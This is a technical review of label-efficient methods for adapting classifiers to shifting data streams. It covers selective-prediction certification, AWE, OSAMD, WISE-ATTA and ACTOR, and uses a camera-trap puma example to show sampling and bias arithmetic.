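In *Adapting to Generalized Online Label Shift by Invariant Representation Learning*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested feature updates on a stream of iWildCam photographs, where both the species frequencies and the appearance of each species changed, and on a stream of Amazon reviews. The methods they compared included the workshop version of OLS-OFU, which updates the features at every step.

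Their own method, Agoe, receives a small labelled batch in each round and learns from stretches of past data of different lengths. HAL is an older method for training on a sequence of labelled batches without forgetting earlier ones. These are the average errors in percent:

| Method | Learns from labels in the stream | iWildCam | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | No | 46.51 | 32.47 |
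| LAME | No | 45.02 | 32.40 |
| Weighted DANN | No | 33.50 | 32.39 |
| Self-supervised feature updates | No | 33.54 | 32.41 |
| HAL | Yes | 18.36 | 29.26 |
| Agoe | Yes | 18.16 | 28.82 |

Updating the features without labels removed 28% of the fixed model's errors on the camera photographs, which is encouraging because the change of location there was real. It made almost no difference on the reviews. LAME, which adjusts only the predictions, helped little on either stream.

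Agoe's large lead on iWildCam probably comes mostly from the labels, because HAL does almost as well. On CIFAR-10 streams where Qian and colleagues varied only the label frequencies, Agoe's lead over self-supervised updates was 0.2 to 1.4 points, compared with 15 points on iWildCam. Labels seem to help much more when the appearance of the classes also changes.

Qian and colleagues also trained a network on all the data, including the stream, and its error on iWildCam was 8.81%. They take this as a sign that some representation makes each species look the same throughout. This is weak evidence, because a network trained on labelled pictures from the stream could also do well by learning each camera's version of a species separately.

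The self-supervised method has been criticised for updating on small samples, which can make the features unstable, and for lacking a theory of what the features converge to. The 2024 version addresses the first problem by accumulating batches, but neither paper tests that version on a stream where the appearance of the classes changes over time.

The updates are also slow and energy-intensive for equipment in the field. On iWildCam, the self-supervised method took 36 seconds and used 5.8 kilojoules per batch, compared with 0.5 seconds and 0.04 kilojoules for the fixed model.

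## Using a few labels from the new location

Unlike unlabelled photographs, labels from a new camera can show whether it is photographing more pumas or just deer that look more like pumas. In the earlier example, 10% of the photographs show pumas, and the model flags 70% of pumas and 30% of deer. Someone who checks 100 flagged photographs from that camera will find about 21 pumas, not the 79 that the label-shift correction implies. Labelled data from other locations can at best suggest what that number might be.

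### How many labels an error rate takes

Estimating a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96/m)²

labels. To measure the 70% flag rate for pumas to within five percentage points, developers need 0.21 × 1,537 = 323 pumas. Only one animal in ten is a puma, so they would have to label about 3,230 random photographs. A margin of ten points takes 81 pumas, or about 810 photographs.

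Sampling separately from the photographs the classifier flags as pumas and those it doesn't takes fewer labels. Pumas make up 21% of the flagged photographs and 4.5% of the others. Measuring both shares to within five points takes about 251 and 67 labels, 318 in total, though the formula is rough for the second share because 67 photographs contain only about three pumas. The developers already know that the classifier flags 34% of the photographs, so the two shares also give the overall frequency of pumas, 0.34 × 0.21 + 0.66 × 0.045 = 0.10.

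These 318 labels are enough to recalibrate the classifier's outputs for this camera. If the mix of species changes again, the two shares will be out of date, but the flag rates for pumas and deer could still be accurate.

### Certifying a model that may abstain

A selective predictor answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to a person. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its precision is the share of those answers that are right. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many labels it takes to certify that precision is at least 90%.

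The test counts the errors in a labelled sample of answers. A model receives the certificate if so few errors would have at most a 5% chance of occurring at a true error rate of 10%. With 179 answers, the limit is 11 errors, and a model with a true error rate of 5% passes about 80% of the time. Certifying 50 groups of inputs at once takes 450 labelled answers per group if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 per group if it is 9%, because 9% is harder to distinguish from 10%.

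A certificate holds only for the distribution that supplied the labels. To see what happens after a shift, the team used CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant. In one test they raised the share of requests outside the assistant's scope to 30%, which is a label shift. In the other they kept the requests the same and turned a fraction of the model's confident correct answers into errors, which changes p(y|x) but not p(x).

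| Change | Response | Precision (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Keep the old threshold | 75.3 | – |
| 30% out of scope | Re-weight with the true frequencies | 93.5 | 45.5 |
| 30% out of scope | Re-weight with estimated ratios | 86.7 | 68.7 |
| 5% of outcomes changed | New labels | 91.3 | 51.7 |
| 10% of outcomes changed | New labels | No certificate | 0 |

The team re-weighted the old labelled sample by resampling it to match the new label mix, then used it to choose a threshold. Resampling with the true label frequencies restored the target precision, but the model then answered fewer than half of the requests. Using the estimated ratios instead let the model answer more requests, but its precision missed the target.

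When only the outcomes change, the ratio of new to old input frequencies is 1 everywhere, so re-weighting by inputs changes nothing. New labels reveal the problem but do not improve the model, and the only remedy in this test was to answer fewer requests. At a severity of 10%, even that failed, probably because errors among the most confident answers had already reached the 10% allowed.

Priye and colleagues also tested a monitor that labels 5% of the traffic and checks for trouble at 40 points. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% change in outcomes only 11.3% of the time. Detection is slow even in a simpler case. A single test at the 5% level needs about 540 labels for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7.5%. If the monitor labels one answer in 20, the model gives about 10,800 answers while those labels are collected, including about 270 extra errors. Repeated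 checks need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which delays detection further.

### Learning when every label arrives

*Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* assumes much more feedback. After each round of predictions, the developer receives the correct label for every input in that round. An ecologist who labels all of one month's photographs before the next month begins would meet this condition.

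With that many labels, the main question is how far back the training data should go. The paper's algorithm, AWE, works with any online learning method the user supplies:

1. Run several copies of the method, each starting in a different round and retiring at a set time.
2. After each round, train the active copies on part of the new labelled data and hold out the rest.
3. Estimate each copy's current accuracy from recent held-out data.
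4. Combine the copies' class scores, weighted by estimated accuracy. Use this combination in the next round if it appears more accurate than the best single copy, and otherwise use that copy.

The copies start at times set by a fixed pattern of long and short overlapping intervals. In a stream of 16 rounds, the copies active at the start of round 9 began in rounds 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If the distribution changed in round 4, the copy from round 5 has trained on four of the five rounds since then and no earlier data. The paper proves that at any time, at least one active copy has trained only on data from the current distribution, and on at least a quarter of the data since the last change.

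The third step also chooses how much history to use. It compares a copy's accuracy over the last r rounds with its accuracy over the last 2r, and doubles r as long as the two are close. Suppose a copy was 80% accurate in the last round, 81% over two rounds, 79% over four and 66% over eight. The algorithm should stop at four rounds and use 79%. However, the published threshold for "close" is very high. With 16 rounds and a 5% failure probability, this 13-point drop would count as a change only if those four rounds had about 92,000 held-out labels. Smaller datasets would probably need a lower threshold.

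For two classes, suppose that the distribution has stayed the same for r rounds, with m held-out labels in each. With high probability, the chosen model's accuracy is then within the order of 1/√(mr) of the best available candidate, up to logarithmic factors. Over a whole stream of T rounds with total drift V, the dynamic regret is at most of the order of

T^(2/3) (V/m)^(1/3) + √(T/m) + (shortfall of the best candidates)

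again up to logarithmic factors. The last term is how far the best candidates fall short of the best possible network, and it depends on the user's learning method. The drift V measures changes in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so the guarantee covers conditional shift as well as label shift. The label-shift trackers described earlier have the same T^(2/3) rate without any new labels, but only if p(x|y) stays fixed.

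The team tested AWE with five learning methods on three datasets that change over time: satellite images, news headlines and arXiv papers. AWE raised average accuracy in all 15 combinations, by 0.55 to 3.24 percentage points on the images, 0.70 to 1.10 on the headlines and 0.13 to 1.67 on the papers. Counting each time period separately, AWE was more accurate than the original method in 149 of 180 comparisons and less accurate in 28. SAOL, an older algorithm that also combines copies, lowered average accuracy by 1.2 to 6.2 points on the images and papers. A simple majority vote among AWE's copies often lowered accuracy too, since most copies may have trained on outdated data or on very little data.

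The original methods learned from the same stream of labels, so these gains come from choosing the right history rather than from having labels.

### Asking for selected labels

A classifier is much less useful if every input still has to be labelled. *Online Continual Adaptation with Active Self-Training* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) presents OSAMD, an algorithm that selects some inputs for labelling after predicting them. It uses two models. A teacher learns only from the labelled inputs and takes large update steps. A student makes the predictions and takes smaller update steps on every input.

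For each input, OSAMD does the following:

1. The teacher proposes a label.
2. The student adjusts itself towards that label and then predicts.
3. The algorithm requests the true label with probability σ/(σ + |H|), where |H| is the distance of the teacher's score from the decision boundary.
4. If the true label arrives, the teacher and the student both learn from it. Otherwise, only the student updates, using the teacher's label.

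With σ = 0.1, the probability of requesting a label is 100% for an input on the boundary, 50% for one with a score of 0.1, and 10% for one with a score of 0.9.

The paper proves that any method that uses no labels can have regret that grows in proportion to the length of the stream, even if the total change is limited. This can happen if the two classes swap places once while the overall distribution of inputs stays the same. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, which analysed recovery times, excludes such cases by assuming that the unlabelled loss is aligned with the true one.

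OSAMD's own dynamic regret is at most of the order of

C/σ² + V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + αT/σ

Here C measures how far the best boundary between the classes moves, V is the total drift, and α is the average loss that remains even with a good boundary. If the classes are perfectly separable with a margin, α is zero, and the rate in V and T matches the best possible rate when all labels are available. Otherwise, the last term grows with the length of the stream. The proof also assumes convex losses, which deep networks do not have, and gives no explicit limit on the number of label requests.

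In the experiments, the inputs changed gradually. Rotating MNIST consists of handwritten digits that slowly turn, Portraits of school photographs over many decades, and Cover-Type of records of forest land. These are accuracies in percent:

| Method | Rotating MNIST | Portraits | Cover-Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels requested | 6.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| OSAMD | 86.8 | 93.7 | 76.8 |
| OSAMD with random requests | 84.9 | 92.7 | 76.1 |
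| Selected labels, no teacher's labels | 81.7 | 91.8 | 75.3 |
| Random labels, ordinary online learning | 81.7 | 91.8 | 75.3 |
| All labels, ordinary online learning | 88.1 | 94.0 | 76.8 |

OSAMD performed nearly as well with a small share of the labels as ordinary learning did with all of them. Selecting which inputs to label helped only when the teacher labeled the rest. The teacher's labels are most reliable when change is gradual, so a sudden move to a new camera would be a harder test. The experiments include no method that works entirely without labels, so they do not show how much the few requested labels added.

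### Newer methods with smaller budgets

Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026), in *WISE-ATTA*, add labels to entropy minimisation and spend at most one label on a batch of 64 images. The method requests labels for batches with unusually many confident predictions, on the reasoning that the network can use a correction more reliably there. Within such a batch, it picks the image whose prediction differs most from that of a slowly changing average of the network. The table gives the error in percent on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 that either adapts continuously or returns to its original state before each new corruption:

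| Method | Labels per batch | Continuous | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 0 | 56.9 | 52.0 |
| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3 | 51.6 |
| EATTA | 1 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| HILTTA | 3 | 53.7 | 52.8 |

The labels reduced the error by several points in the continuous stream. With resets, they made little difference, and three of the four results with labels were worse than ETA's result without labels. In these tests, labels seem to have helped mainly by limiting the damage that builds up over a long run of updates.

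*Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (Bang, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a CLIP model frozen and stores the requested labels in a memory. When CLIP is uncertain about a new image, the paper's method, ACTOR, finds the two most similar labelled images. If these are close enough and have the same label, ACTOR uses that label. Otherwise it keeps CLIP's prediction and may request the true label for later use.

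With labels for up to 10% of the images, ACTOR raised CLIP's average accuracy on ten datasets from 61.9% to 70.7%. Combined with TDA, which uses no labels, it raised accuracy from 68.1% to 72.7%. On ImageNet and four variants of it, the gain over TDA was only 1.2 points. Two methods that trained CLIP's text prompts on the same labels were about 2.5 points less accurate than ACTOR, so accuracy depends on how a method uses the labels as well as how many it has.

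The five approaches make very different demands:

| Approach | Labels used | When they arrive | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | At least 179 answers in the example above | Before certification | Precision, while the distribution stays the same |
| AWE | All | After each round | Regret under any gradual or occasional shift |
| OSAMD | 2–18% in experiments | Right after the prediction | Regret, for convex losses and nearly separable classes |
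| WISE-ATTA | 0.8–1.6% | Before the next batch | None |
| ACTOR | Up to 10% | After the prediction, possibly later | None |

### Labels that arrive late

An expert may take days to label a photograph, and a hospital has to wait a day to learn whether a patient needed a ventilator within 24 hours. Huzaifa and colleagues tested such delays on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings, with one label for every two batches. These are WISE-ATTA's errors in percent:

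| Delay (batches) | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.6 | 58.0 |
| 50 | 65.3 | 67.9 |
| 100 | 65.2 | 71.9 |
| 150 | 65.8 | 92.2 |
| 200 | 66.2 | 93.0 |

The vision transformer's error was 66.8% without any labels, so late labels were worse than none. Two other ways of choosing labels led to a similar collapse. The late labels were still correct and every image in the stream was a drawing, so the harm probably came from applying corrections chosen for an earlier state of the network after the network had changed. The team suggests giving recent labels more weight.

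ACTOR avoids this problem because its network never changes, so a late label fits the stored image features as well as one that arrives on time. A late label still helps fewer images, and labels from the dry season may be misleading in the wet season.

Delayed labels also weaken AWE's main advantage. If labels arrive three rounds late, its accuracy estimates are three rounds out of date, so it cannot respond to a change until three rounds after it happens.

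### Labels that exist only for some predictions

Sometimes the model's own output determines which labels exist. Suppose rangers check only the photographs that the puma classifier flags. At the camera described above, they would find pumas in 7% of all photographs. They would not check the 66% that are unflagged, and any number of those could contain pumas, so the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 73%. Labeling more flagged photographs would not narrow this range.

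Checking a few random unflagged photographs solves the problem. Out of 1,000 photographs, the rangers could check all 340 flagged ones and a random 5% of the other 660, or 33. They would find 70 pumas among the flagged photographs and an average of 1.5 in the random sample. Each puma in the sample counts as 20, because the rangers checked one in 20 of the unflagged photographs, so the estimate averages 70 + 30 = 100 pumas, the correct number. Its standard deviation is about 24 pumas, which the rangers could reduce by checking more of the unflagged photographs.

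Requested labels create a similar bias. Suppose a model is confident about 90% of inputs and wrong on 5% of them, and uncertain about the other 10% and wrong on 40% of them. Its true error rate is 8.5%. If 10% of the confident inputs and half of the uncertain ones are labelled, the error rate among the labelled inputs is 17.5%. Dividing each labelled example's weight by its probability of selection removes the bias. OSAMD's random requests allow this because every input has a known, positive probability of selection.

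WISE-ATTA and ACTOR mostly use fixed rules to choose which inputs to label, so many inputs have no chance of being chosen, and weighting the chosen ones cannot make up for those left out. ACTOR requests labels only when CLIP is uncertain, and WISE-ATTA favours images whose predictions are still changing. Both are likely to miss steady, confident mistakes, such as deer classified as pumas because of the background. Labelling a small random sample of inputs, and keeping those labels separate from the ones used for adaptation, would reveal such mistakes and give an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

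Random checks are not enough when a prediction changes the outcome. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient early and the patient then does not need a ventilator, the record will show a false alarm. Learning what would have happened without the warning requires withholding some warnings at random, which may be unethical, or making assumptions about how doctors respond to them.
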